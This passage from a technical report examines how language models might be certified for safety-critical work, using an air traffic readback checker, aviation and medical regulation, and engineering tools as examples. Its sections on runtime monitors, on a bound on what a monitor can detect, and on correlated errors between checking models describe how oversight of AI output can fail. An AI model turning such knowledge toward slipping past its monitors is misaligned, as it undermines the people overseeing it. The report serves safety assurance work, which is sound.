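*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) distinguishes monitors that look for forbidden words or patterns, monitors that enforce rules about meaning, and monitors that predict unsafe behaviour. Constrained decoding already enforces patterns as the model writes. Enforcing rules about meaning requires output that a program can interpret.

Suppose a language model turns a controller's spoken plan into a record with a callsign, an action and a flight level. A conventional program could check that the callsign is in the flight database, that the level is above the terrain, and that no conflicting aircraft has been assigned the same level. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing language models that give industrial advice, similarly has the model propose an action record and an independent evaluator decide whether the record is eligible and report the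 first check it failed. The framework is for evaluation and doesn't offer the guarantees of a certified runtime monitor.

These checks can prevent harm even if the model's record doesn't match the request. If the controller wanted level 120 and the model wrote 130, the record can pass only if 130 is also free and above the terrain. The safety argument can therefore rest on the program if every record it accepts is safe to carry out, which is the property Wan and colleagues require.

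Free text is much harder to check. A program can confirm that every number in a medical summary appears in the patient's notes, but the summary might still pair a dose with the wrong drug. To detect that error, the monitor has to understand both texts about as well as the model does. If engineers use a second language model as the monitor, that model needs the higher assurance level that the first one could not reach.

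### A false "match"

A wrong "match" looks the same as a correct one, so the monitor has to examine the exchange itself. A simple program could extract the flight level from each transcript and block "match" if the two levels differ. This would catch many errors in standard phraseology, but not in some of the phrases that engineers wanted a language model to handle.

Engineers then have to decide whether the program should block those phrases or let them through. If it blocks them, the system approves only readbacks that the program could have approved alone. If it lets them through, their safety depends entirely on the model. Blocking is easier to certify, and the model could still be useful. For example, it might detect that a pilot has repeated the right level as a question and return "unclear". Its mistakes could then cause false alarms, but they could never lead the system to approve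 a readback that the program had rejected.

Even this program can't detect an error that is missing from the transcript. Wan and colleagues prove a general limit for two situations that require different decisions. Let α be the largest chance that the monitor allows something unsafe, β the largest acceptable chance that it blocks something safe, and δ a measure from 0 to 1 of how different the two situations look to the monitor. Then

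α + β + δ ≥ 1

If speech recognition transcribes a wrong level as the right one, the transcript is identical to that of a correct readback, so δ is 0. A monitor that blocks at most 5% of correct readbacks must then allow at least 95% of these wrong ones.

A better monitor would use other information. Nagarajan and colleagues note that a runtime monitor can watch the larger system's behaviour instead of the untrusted function. Many airliners transmit the level the crew has selected on the autopilot, and a conventional program could compare it with the level the controller has entered for that flight. This check would catch a wrong level however the pilot phrased the readback. An aircraft descending from level 200 to level 120 at 2,000 feet a minute takes four minutes to reach its cleared level, which usually leaves time for a correction.

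Such a monitor would cover only levels, and only for aircraft that transmit the data. But where it works, it could carry much of the safety argument, and the language model would mainly provide an earlier warning.

### Two models with shared blind spots

If no simple program can check an answer, engineers may add a second language model to check it. Suppose the first model misses a faulty readback with probability a and the second with probability b. If their errors are independent, both miss it with probability ab. Two models that each miss one in 77 would together miss about one in 6,000, the rate required earlier when the controller relies on the checker. Supporting a rate of one in 77 for one model takes about 230 failure-free tests, while supporting one in 6,000 by testing the pair directly takes about 18,000.

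If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both models are wrong is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, the two models in the example would both miss one faulty readback in 136 instead of one in 6,000. For two models that are each wrong 8% of the time, the formula gives a 4.8% chance that both are wrong, compared with 0.64% if they were independent, so the second model would catch only about 40% of the first one's errors.

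Choosing the better response is less precise than checking a readback, so the correlation for readbacks could be quite different. But models also share errors on questions with definite answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across different companies and architectures. When one model graded another, it accepted wrong answers that it shared, which inflated the measured accuracy of models weaker than itself.

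Nuclear engineers' established defence against shared software faults is to use different designs, according to *GURU* (2026), but this may help less with language tasks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of judging model and still found correlated errors. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

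A less accurate model can sometimes be a better second opinion. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models averaged 89% accuracy and small open ones 66%, but the correlation between the two groups' errors was only 0.07. Based on these averages, a leading model and a small one would both be wrong about 4.8% of the time, compared with 5.5% for two leading models. But the small model would also be wrong about 33% of the time when the leading model was right, which is more false alarms than a controller would tolerate.

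Two readback models can also fail together because they read the same transcript. Suppose speech recognition makes one faulty readback in 200 look correct, and each model independently misses one in 100 of the rest. Both models then miss about one faulty readback in 196, and transcription errors cause 98% of those misses. A third model would make almost no difference, but a second speech recognition system might.

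Without evidence that the model and the checker make errors independently, engineers have to test the pair as a single system, which takes as many failure-free tests as one model with the same target.

### The controller as a checker

Hearing the pilot's voice gives a controller one advantage over a second language model. But seeing the model's answer first can make the controller more likely to repeat its mistakes. Researchers call this tendency to accept automated advice "automation bias."

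A randomised trial in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group's diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with unmodified recommendations. Making the advice optional was therefore not enough to protect against its errors.

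An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*, suggests that experience helps only partly. The researchers gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms and told them the suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. The system was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures don't predict how often controllers would accept a false "match".

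They do show why a safety case can't treat the controller as an independent checker. In the earlier example, the controller missed one faulty readback in ten and the checker missed one in 600. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same faulty readback one time in 6,000. If controllers accepted half of the checker's false "match" answers, that would rise to one in 1,200, five times as often.

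Even a controller who always accepted the checker's answer would miss only one faulty readback in 600, compared with one in ten without the checker. Over-reliance is more dangerous when the checker is less accurate than the controller. If the checker missed one faulty readback in five during emergencies, a controller who always accepted its answer would miss twice as many as one working alone.

Explanations may not solve the problem. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. People also defer more when an answer is harder to verify, so a controller who would have to replay a recording to check a "match" may be especially likely to accept it.

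The designers could instead show only "mismatch" and "unclear", so that controllers never see an explicit approval. Controllers might still learn to treat the absence of a warning as approval. The designers could test for this in a simulator by playing faulty readbacks that the checker has wrongly passed and counting how many the controllers catch. But at the rates in the example, a false "match" would occur only once in 1,000 hours of traffic, and a simulator session would need to include these errors far more often. Controllers who have just seen the checker fail are likely to listen more carefully than those who have worked with it for months without noticing a mistake.

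## What do regulators accept today?

As of October 2026, European aviation has no binding technical requirements written for language models. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed general requirements for AI that address narrowness more clearly than determinism. EASA would require applicants to declare the conditions in which a system may operate and would not allow the system to learn in service. Its published summaries do not list repeatable output as a requirement.

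### Law, proposals and guidance

The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but it applies to aviation only indirectly. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly to products such as toys and medical devices, while for civil aviation, motor vehicles and railways the Act relies mainly on each sector's own legislation to adopt them. EASA is therefore writing requirements for aviation. Its terms of reference list the regulations on air traffic management and its ground equipment, so the requirements should eventually cover a readback checker in a control centre.

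The first draft is NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that EASA published for comment on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They are general, and a second proposal is supposed to connect them to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other parts of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and that EASA's responses and the second proposal were still pending.

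EASA also publishes concept papers, which show applicants what it is likely to expect. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers machine learning. In it, EASA says that the paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance and that following it does not guarantee approval. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August.

An applicant doesn't have to wait for the final rules. EASA can refer to the concept paper in a certification review item, a document that records how an applicant and the agency will handle an unusual feature of one project. This gives the applicant something to work towards, but the two sides still have to agree on much of the evidence case by case, and the result would be a weak precedent for a different model or task.

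A standard for machine learning could eventually do much of what DO-178C does for conventional software. A joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been drafting one, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. In March 2024, EASA said the standard was unfinished and planned to draw on the group's work as it progressed to complete the accepted ways of meeting the concept paper's objectives. The standard would help an applicant only with the techniques it covers, and only once regulators recognise it.

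| Document | Status in October 2026 | Techniques covered |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties starting in December 2027 or August 2028 | AI in general, but aviation mainly through its own rules |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Supervised and unsupervised learning |
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Non-binding guidance | Machine learning, including deep learning |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Draft of non-binding guidance | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |

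The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan for developing policy, so an applicant can't certify a product against it. The FAA accepts alternatives to DO-178C in principle, so an American applicant would also have to negotiate a method for the particular project.

### Are language models in scope?

According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), NPA 2025-07 covers systems that learn from data through supervised learning (using examples labelled with the right answer) or unsupervised learning (using unlabelled examples). EASA expects to extend the framework later to other techniques, including generative models.

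The readback checker is hard to place in this scheme. Engineers would fine-tune it by supervised learning, on exchanges labelled with the right verdict, and it returns one of three labels, as a classifier might. But it starts as a model trained to generate text. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, gives large language models as an example of hybrid AI, a category that mixes machine learning with reasoning from explicit knowledge. If EASA sorts systems by technique, limiting the output to three labels may not bring the checker within the first proposal. An applicant could argue that the finished product is a classifier, but would need EASA to agree.

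Proposed Issue 03 may clarify where language models fit. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post summarising the opening chapters of the 239-page draft, Issue 03 is limited to artificial narrow intelligence, meaning systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts, and treats artificial general intelligence as beyond what regulators can currently certify. The post reports that the draft includes large language models, but allows off-the-shelf ones only with strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of their performance.

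EASA's announcement mentions reinforcement learning and symbolic AI but not language models, so the third point currently depends on the blog's reading of a draft. If that reading is right, the criticality limits will matter more for the readback checker than its inclusion in the scope. If the limits allowed only minor failure effects, the checker could not be used in any control room where controllers relied on it to prevent a loss of separation.

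"Narrow" here describes the system's job, so the model can keep its other abilities. Engineers couldn't verify from the weights that it had lost them. An off-the-shelf model that can write poetry might qualify as part of a narrow system if its declared function is to compare readbacks. The restrictions on its inputs and outputs would then be part of the evidence that it stays within that function.

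### Authority and harm

EASA sorts AI systems into four levels by how they share work with people, as described in its September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The last column applies them to versions of the readback checker.

| Level | Role of the AI | Possible readback checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information with no direct user and no link to decisions | Counts types of readback error in old recordings |
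| 1 | Supports a person's perception, analysis or decisions | Shows its verdict to the controller |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Asks the pilot to repeat the message, while the controller can intervene |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | Handles readbacks without a controller listening |

The worked example is at Level 1, and the first proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA assesses safety impact separately, so a low level doesn't mean that failures are harmless. In the earlier example, the tolerable miss rate fell from one in 600 when the controller still listened to every readback to one in 6,000 when the controller had stopped listening, but the checker is at Level 1 in both cases. In its paper, EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal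 and abnormal operations.

According to mefby, each AI system or subsystem receives an assurance level based on the harm its failure could cause, much as conventional software does. Aircraft systems use development assurance levels, and air traffic systems use software assurance levels. EASA also plans to initially limit how critical an AI system can be, as it explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article about the proposal. The article quotes Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, as saying that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or the lower half of Level 3 before 2035. Rules for a level may therefore exist long before anyone gains approval under them.

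mefby describes one proposed concession. An applicant who demonstrates that a system makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level reduced by one. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and an EASA board would have to approve it. Traditional certification counts the harm from a system's failures without giving credit for accidents it prevents, so this would be a substantial change.

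The readback checker looks like a good candidate, since it gives the controller a second chance to catch an error. But an applicant who ignored automation bias could overstate the benefit.

The draft also allows applicants to gather experience through "shadow operations", according to mefby. The checker would process live traffic while controllers worked without seeing its answers. Engineers could then measure its errors on real exchanges, though someone would still have to listen to the recordings to find the faulty readbacks. Shadow operations could not be used to measure automation bias, because controllers can't rely on answers they never see. The applicant would also need simulator trials or a limited period of real use to show a benefit to the whole operation.

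EASA applies a different test to AI tools that approved organisations use in their work. If people or other software fully and independently verify a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, which is a formal finding that its output can be trusted for a stated purpose. If the organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, it should qualify the tool to a level that suits the risk. Suppose a language model drafts test cases for the readback checker. If engineers check each case against the requirements, a wrong case wastes their time. But if they also rely on the model to cover every important case, they would need separate evidence that it does, because reviewing the cases it wrote won't reveal what it left out.

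### Evidence from the training data

Since engineers can't trace a model's weights to requirements, EASA proposes learning assurance, which examines the data and the process that produced the model. The aim is to show that the data are correct, complete and representative, and that the model works on cases it has not seen. Under this approach, the developer of a readback checker would have to:

1. Declare the operational domain, including what the checker must not be used for.
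2. Collect exchanges that represent that domain, record where they came from and check their labels.
3. Keep the training, validation and test sets independent of one another.
4. Train the model and show that it performs well enough on unseen exchanges, including abnormal ones.
5. Install it and verify the installed version.
6. Monitor it in service against measurable targets.

mefby reports that EASA draws this process as a W. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements and design down one side and the matching tests up the other. For AI, one V covers the data and training, and another covers the implementation. The second is needed because the installed model can differ from the trained one, as described earlier.

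According to mefby, EASA also treats the operational domain as a "proxy" for traceability. A reviewer who can't connect an answer to a line of code can at least confirm that the system gave the answer under conditions for which it was declared fit. This is much weaker than tracing the answer to code. If the checker returns "match" for a wrong flight level in an ordinary exchange, the input was inside the domain, but the answer is still unexplained. The proxy shows which test results are relevant, and the safety claim then depends on how good those results are.

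Off-the-shelf language models fit learning assurance poorly for a different reason. According to EASA's September paper, a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process behind it. A developer can document every readback used for fine-tuning, but the model learned most of its language from a far larger body of text that somebody else collected. The developer may not know what that text contained and can't easily show that it was correct or representative of anything relevant to aviation.

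The same gap makes it harder to keep test data independent. If the original training text included transcripts from a public air traffic dataset, the model may have already seen some of the test exchanges, and its score would overstate how well it handles new ones. Testing on new recordings that the developer has never published would avoid this problem, but it would not supply the missing evidence about the rest of the training. That may be why the draft, as mefby reports it, combines performance evaluation with limits on criticality.

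Training a small model from scratch on documented readbacks would solve the data problem, but that model may handle unusual calls less well than models whose training is less well documented.

### Is determinism required?

EASA's September paper lists the evidence the agency expects for AI assurance, including defined requirements, verification and validation, robustness tests, performance monitoring and configuration control (a record of exactly which version is in use). Deterministic output is not on the list. Issue 02 does mention the "stochastic origin" of machine-learning behaviour, but as a reason models are harder for people to understand, which is one of the challenges its guidance is meant to address.

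The published summaries are too general to be read as permission to sample, and a final specification or a condition in a single project could still require repeatable output. The ordinary software around the model also has to meet the traditional standards. *Characterisation of AI*, from the UK nuclear regulator ONR, lists indeterminate behaviour among the characteristics that affect whether an AI component can be adopted and assured. Indeterminate behaviour is therefore a matter for assessment, with no sign of a general ban.

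Determinism would help an applicant meet EASA's proposed requirements for configuration control and traceable records, since it makes versions easier to compare and answers easier to replay. It does little to meet the separate requirement for robustness, because a deterministic checker can still change its answer when the input is reworded. Determinism can therefore make evidence easier to collect and check, but nothing in EASA's summaries suggests it would reduce the amount required.

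### Frozen models and approved changes

EASA told Halldale that certified systems may not learn continuously during operation. Developers have to train them offline and introduce new versions through a controlled, documented process. The FAA's roadmap similarly distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in operation, from learning AI, which continues to change.

"Frozen" therefore means fixed between approved versions. A readback checker running on its own computer can meet this requirement, but a hosted model is very hard to use because the provider controls its configuration. A contract might require the provider to give notice of every change, but the operator would still need enough time to test each one before it took effect.

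Freezing the weights may not be enough for a language model, because the text in its prompt also affects its behaviour. Deng and colleagues' readback monitor, for example, adds similar past exchanges to the prompt of a frozen model, so its answers can change when staff add a new exchange to the stored examples. Configuration control would have to cover those examples and the fixed instructions too. For information that has to change during operation, such as the list of callsigns in the sector, tests would have to show that ordinary changes don't affect verdicts on other flights.

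Medical regulation has a more developed way to approve updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers propose a predetermined change control plan when they apply for authorisation of a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and the risks they may bring. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. Blue Goat Cyber, which advises device makers on security, notes that these plans are optional and that the FDA updated its final guidance on them on 18 August 2025.

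A similar plan for the readback checker might let engineers retrain it on recordings from new airlines. It could require them to review every verdict that changed on the old recordings and then test the new version on fresh faulty readbacks. Extending the checker to French would be outside the plan because it would change the declared domain.

This would remove the wait for a separate decision on each update, but engineers would still have to test each one. In the earlier example, they needed about 1,800 faulty readbacks without a miss to support a miss rate of one in 600, and one sector took four months to produce them. If every retrained version needs a fresh sample of that size, the plan can allow at most about three updates a year for that sector. Engineers could update more often only if they had recordings from similar sectors or a convincing argument that some of the old evidence still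 applied.

The AI Act could make European manufacturers more reluctant to update their models. Mondaq reports that the duties for high-risk AI used as a safety component in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Systems already in service by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A medical manufacturer could avoid the new duties by leaving an older model unchanged, even when changes in the patient population are a good reason to retrain it. The size of this effect will depend on which changes regulators count as significant.

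### The pilots' objection

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, rejects an important part of this approach. It told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It wants AI on aircraft and in air traffic control to meet the same standards as any other system, and says that calling a system AI doesn't justify understanding it less well.

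EASA also says that AI must not lower safety expectations, so the disagreement is about what should count as evidence. Learning assurance relies on evidence about data and performance because nobody can follow a model's reasoning weight by weight. The pilots' association considers interpretability and traceability essential throughout a system's life. Applied literally, that requirement would probably exclude most large neural networks, including many that recognise runways or other aircraft.

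A deterministic readback checker would address only part of the objection, because investigators could replay a verdict but still couldn't follow the processing behind it. The association also warns that AI systems may invent answers when they reach the limits of their domain. Limiting the checker to a closed list of verdicts would prevent invented text, but it could still return the wrong verdict.

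According to mefby, EASA requires different explanations for different people. Users need timely information that helps them do their work, while engineers and investigators need more technical detail. When the checker reports a "mismatch", it could highlight "one two zero" in the instruction and "one one zero" in the readback, and an ordinary program could confirm that the two values differ. The controller could judge the warning at a glance. A "match" is harder to explain because there is no difference to highlight, and a false "match" is the dangerous error.

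The association also wants people to remain the only decision-makers, and it cautions against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority. A checker that only advises the controller is easier to reconcile with this position than one that contacts the pilot by itself, so the objection applies more strongly to Level 2, which the first proposal would also cover.

### Medical devices and other industries

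The FDA's framework appears to cover language models. According to Blue Goat Cyber, draft FDA guidance defines AI-enabled device functions broadly enough to include foundation models and large language models that produce a clinical or operational output. This suggests that the FDA would judge a language model mainly by its medical function and evidence, as it would another type of AI. The draft doesn't create requirements for applications, and being covered by it doesn't mean a product has been shown to be safe.

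A medical device's intended use works much like an operational domain. A model that flags possible drug interactions for a pharmacist has a different intended use from one that advises patients directly, even if both have the same weights. The change control plan limits which later versions the original authorisation can cover. Neither mechanism depends on repeatable output, though it would help a manufacturer compare two versions.

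Regulators are also trying to make their approaches more consistent across countries. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international group of medical device regulators, covers AI devices throughout their life cycle. It builds on earlier principles for good machine-learning practice. National authorities would still decide whether to authorise a particular device.

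Under the AI Act, requirements for road vehicles, like those for aviation, come mainly through the sector's own legislation. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, complements the existing automotive safety standards. It can help a manufacturer organise its evidence, but following it doesn't mean the vehicle is approved.

Industrial safety standards were written mostly for conventional software. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at the three strictest of its four safety levels. That advice covers only fault correction, so it doesn't settle how to assess a language model that performs some other function.

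ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, is more directly useful, although it is informative and doesn't certify anything. It puts AI components into three classes. Engineers can assure the first class with existing safety standards. The second needs additional methods, but engineers can identify what those methods must establish. For the third, they can't yet identify a sufficient set of methods. A readback checker limited to a list of phrases might belong in the second class, because engineers could test every phrase. One that accepts any wording a controller would understand could easily fall into the third. The classes show why narrowing a component's input can matter more than making its output repeatable.

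In railways too, the AI Act works mainly through sector legislation. A railway supplier, like an aviation applicant, would therefore have to satisfy the existing safety rules while the AI requirements that will supplement them are still developing.

### What is close to approval?

The aviation projects closest to approval seem to involve other kinds of AI. Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that EASA's first AI applications might appear within 12 months. He expected the first to be systems that warn pilots when an aircraft may run off the end of a runway, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. This forecast does not establish that either received approval. Both tasks can be checked against physical quantities such as speed, position and distance, but the meaning of a readback cannot be measured this way.

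EASA's other published examples are mostly demonstrations. Issue 02 includes cases where developers had partly applied the guidance, such as visual landing guidance, automatic taxiing and a system that suggests radio frequencies to pilots. The radio system is the closest to air traffic communication, but suggesting a wrong frequency can have very different consequences from missing a readback error. Waller's list of aviation uses is also mostly computer vision, and it includes natural language processing as support for maintenance troubleshooting.

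A language model has at least been investigated for use in aircraft maintenance. According to EASA's report on one of its AI events, the Lufthansa Group presented its work on a troubleshooting assistant built on a large language model. A mechanic can test a suggested cause before acting on it, so such an assistant might qualify as a tool whose output people independently verify. Independent verification is less practical for a readback checker, because a controller has only a few seconds to judge a readback and replaying the recording each time would remove most of the checker's benefit.

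## Which tasks could such models serve?

Two equally narrow models can need very different evidence if they do different tasks. Five properties of the task account for most of the difference:

- the severity of an error that nobody notices
- the size of the output set, meaning how many different answers the model can give
- how easily a person or a program can check an answer
- what it costs when the model abstains
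- the time available for falling back on another method

| Task | Worst result of an unnoticed error | Output set | Checking an answer | Cost of abstention | Time for a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing engineering requirements | A defect reaches the product | A flag or no flag, with a comment | Easy for a flag, hard for no flag | Low | Days or weeks |
| Suggesting causes of an aircraft fault | The real fault remains | Free text, or entries in a manual | The mechanic tests the cause | Low | Minutes to hours |
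| Filling fields from clinical notes | A wrong statistic or a wrong dose | Set values for each field | Quick for a filled field, slow for a blank one | Low | Minutes to weeks |
| Entering spoken commands in a controller's display | A wrong level on the display | Thousands of commands | Quick, because the controller knows what he or she said | Low | Seconds |
| Detecting readback errors | A collision | Three answers | Hard for "match" | Low if the controller is listening | Seconds to minutes |
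| Helping a crew choose between options | Loss of the aircraft | Free text, or a list of options | Hard under a heavy workload | Low if the crew stays in practice | Seconds to an hour |
| Controlling an aircraft directly | Loss of the aircraft | Depends on the controls | Only a program can do it in time | High | Often seconds |

Limiting a model to a few possible outputs helps less than the case for narrow models implies, because those outputs can still be hard to check. The readback checker has only three answers, for example, but "match" is very hard to check. An engineer can check a comment on a requirement by reading the two together, even though the comment could contain any text.

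### Tools for engineers

Di Miscio and Saracino (2026), in *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, describe a tool at NVIDIA that reviews the software requirements for DriveOS, its operating system for vehicles. They estimate that a manual review would take tens of thousands of engineering days, because thousands of documents and requirements produce tens of millions of pairs to compare. The arithmetic is plausible, since 7,000 requirements make about 24.5 million pairs, which would take about 51,000 eight-hour days at a minute each.

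The tool works in eight phases. Five are deterministic, such as fetching the requirements and saving the results, and two are hybrid. In the remaining phase, language models judge whether the requirements are correct, complete, consistent and properly broken down. Di Miscio and Saracino write, "The model may be non-deterministic; the governance had better not be." Their design limits harm by letting the models flag requirements but not edit them, so it doesn't rely on repeatable output.

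ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, classifies a software tool by whether it could introduce or hide an error and how likely someone is to notice. Di Miscio and Saracino say their tool could hide an error, but other checks would very probably catch it. They therefore expect the tool to get the lowest classification, which requires no qualification. They also state that nobody may use the tool as the sole evidence that requirements are adequate.

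This reasoning is stronger for the pairs the tool flags than for the pairs it passes. An engineer reads every flag, so a false one wastes some time. But the company wants the tool because people can't review millions of pairs, so nobody will check most of the pairs it passes. Di Miscio and Saracino recognise this danger and tune the tool to miss as little as possible, accepting more false alarms, but they give no error rates. Engineers could measure the misses by planting defects in old requirements. If the tool found 59 out of 59, they could claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of defects like those.

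An ordinary program can check requirements for missing units, broken trace links and vague words such as "fast". A language model is more useful when two requirements contradict each other in different words, for example when one gives a sensor 50 milliseconds to respond and another has it send data "ten times a second".

Some engineers want to go further and have language models write or criticise safety cases. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) found 14 works on the idea, eight of which described a test of it. None of the tests convinced the two NASA researchers. Some tests asked models about the notation for safety arguments, which online manuals explain. Others asked models to reproduce arguments or objections that people had already written. In one of these, a model fully identified more than half of the known objections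 to 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. But the examples were small, came from academic papers, and were older than the models' training data, so the models may have seen the answers.

Graydon and Lehman also doubt that the tools would save much effort, because the thinking is the part of a safety case that takes the most effort. Supervising a model's argument is a different task from writing one, and nobody knows how well people can supervise. If models mainly reproduce common arguments and objections, engineers could get the same help from a printed set of argument patterns and a checklist.

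Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, is more favourable. He expects that engineers, who now have to justify using AI, will one day have to justify not using it. The experimental evidence is still closer to the NASA view. Yu (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and found that human reviewers still had to refine the models' reviews of safety arguments. Today's models would probably do better, but they would still need a fairer test. Two groups of engineers could review the same requirements with planted defects, one group using the model and the other a checklist. If the group using the model didn't find more defects in the same time, the checklist would be the better tool.

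### Maintenance and document assistants

The Lufthansa Group investigated its troubleshooting assistant under an Innovation Partnership Contract, which EASA (2025) describes as a way to explore real-life solutions with industry. EASA's agenda (2025) lists Martin Ricklin of Swiss International Air Lines, one of the project's presenters, on a panel about AI tools inside approved aviation organisations. Such an assistant would fit most easily in these organisations, since a mechanic tests each suggestion. EASA's event announcement gives no performance results.

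According to Computer & Automation's *How legally compliant is AI in maintenance?*, the testing body TÜV SÜD and the company Calvin Risk have assessed an AI maintenance assistant from Lufthansa Industry Solutions against the EU AI Act. This assistant may not be the system discussed above, and an assessment of legal compliance doesn't show how often a suggested cause of a fault is right.

Engineers could narrow a troubleshooting assistant by letting it return only procedures from the approved maintenance manual. If it suggested the wrong procedure, the mechanic would then run a valid test on the wrong part. This is dangerous when the fault is intermittent, because it may happen to disappear after the mechanic replaces the suggested part. The test would then seem to confirm the suggestion, and the aircraft would fly with the real fault uncorrected. An airline would therefore need to know how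 often faults return after a repair, with and without the assistant, as well as how often the assistant's suggestions included the right cause.

When the aircraft's computers report a fault code, a lookup table can find the procedure. The language model is useful when the only information is a pilot's written description. Lufthansa Group's *Research and development* describes a narrower tool that analyses logbook entries to identify repeat faults. It might connect "hyd leak LH gear" with "fluid at left main wheel", and an engineer could check the connection by reading both entries. An ordinary text classifier or search program may do this well enough.

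Document assistants raise a different problem because a reader can't test a statement about past accidents the way a mechanic tests a part. *Building Trust in the Skies* (Iyengar, Tiselska and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping the facts in a database. The paper cites earlier work in which even models tuned for a technical field invented 15% to 25% of their answers. In its system, a language model turns the user's question into a database query, which the user can see. The database runs the query over 68,681 US accident records from 1990 to 2025, and a model puts the result into words. The important restriction is that the facts come from the records.

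The researchers say this is more accurate than a language model alone. It can still produce a valid query that answers the wrong question, and few safety analysts can read query code well enough to notice. The records also use different names for the same aircraft, such as "B737-800" and "Boeing 737-800". The system flags likely duplicates, but until a person merges them, a count of accidents could be too low with no sign of the error. For questions that analysts ask every month, a fixed search form with menus would be easier to verify.

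The organisers of a 2026 forum in Brussels, which drew about 240 aviation professionals, were similarly cautious about such tools. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) reports that AI-supported safety tools have no clearly defined approval path. It suggests running them beside existing methods at first and having them answer "I don't know" when confidence is low. That answer does little harm here, because an analyst can search the records instead.

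### Fixed fields from clinical notes and spoken commands

Hospitals keep a lot of patient information in free-text notes. A language model could use these notes to fill fixed fields, such as the patient's current drug, its dose, and whether the patient is allergic to penicillin. Engineers can narrow this task by using constrained decoding to limit each field to valid values and by having the model copy the words that support each value. A program can then confirm that those words are in the note, and a nurse can read them in context.

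The program can't confirm that the words support the value. For example, a note might say, "Stopped warfarin 5 mg last month, now on apixaban 5 mg twice daily". If the model gives warfarin 5 mg as the current drug, it is wrong, even though every word it copied is in the note. A nurse who read the sentence would notice the mistake. A blank field is harder to check, because someone has to read the whole note to see whether the information was there.

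The required evidence depends on who uses the fields. An occasional wrong value in a research register slightly distorts a statistic, but the same value could harm a patient if a doctor prescribes from it without checking the note. If the notes follow a form with fixed headings, a few search patterns may be enough to extract the values. For new patients, staff could enter the values directly. A language model is most useful for years of old notes written by many people in different styles.

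*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a similar task in air traffic control. It continued the work on ground-control transmissions described earlier, using 500 transmissions from the United States and Europe. The models had to name each action in a controller's instruction and fill in the callsign, altitude, runway, conditions and other fields. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 0.737 on F1, a common measure that penalizes both wrong and missing fields, but it got every action and all required fields right in 44.2% of transmissions. The best result on this second measure was 61.4%, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash with rules and examples in its prompt.

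Much the same would happen with clinical notes. If a model fills each of 20 fields correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, only 82% of its records are completely right. Strict scoring explains part of the gap in the air traffic results, since some outputs put the right heading in a neighbouring field.

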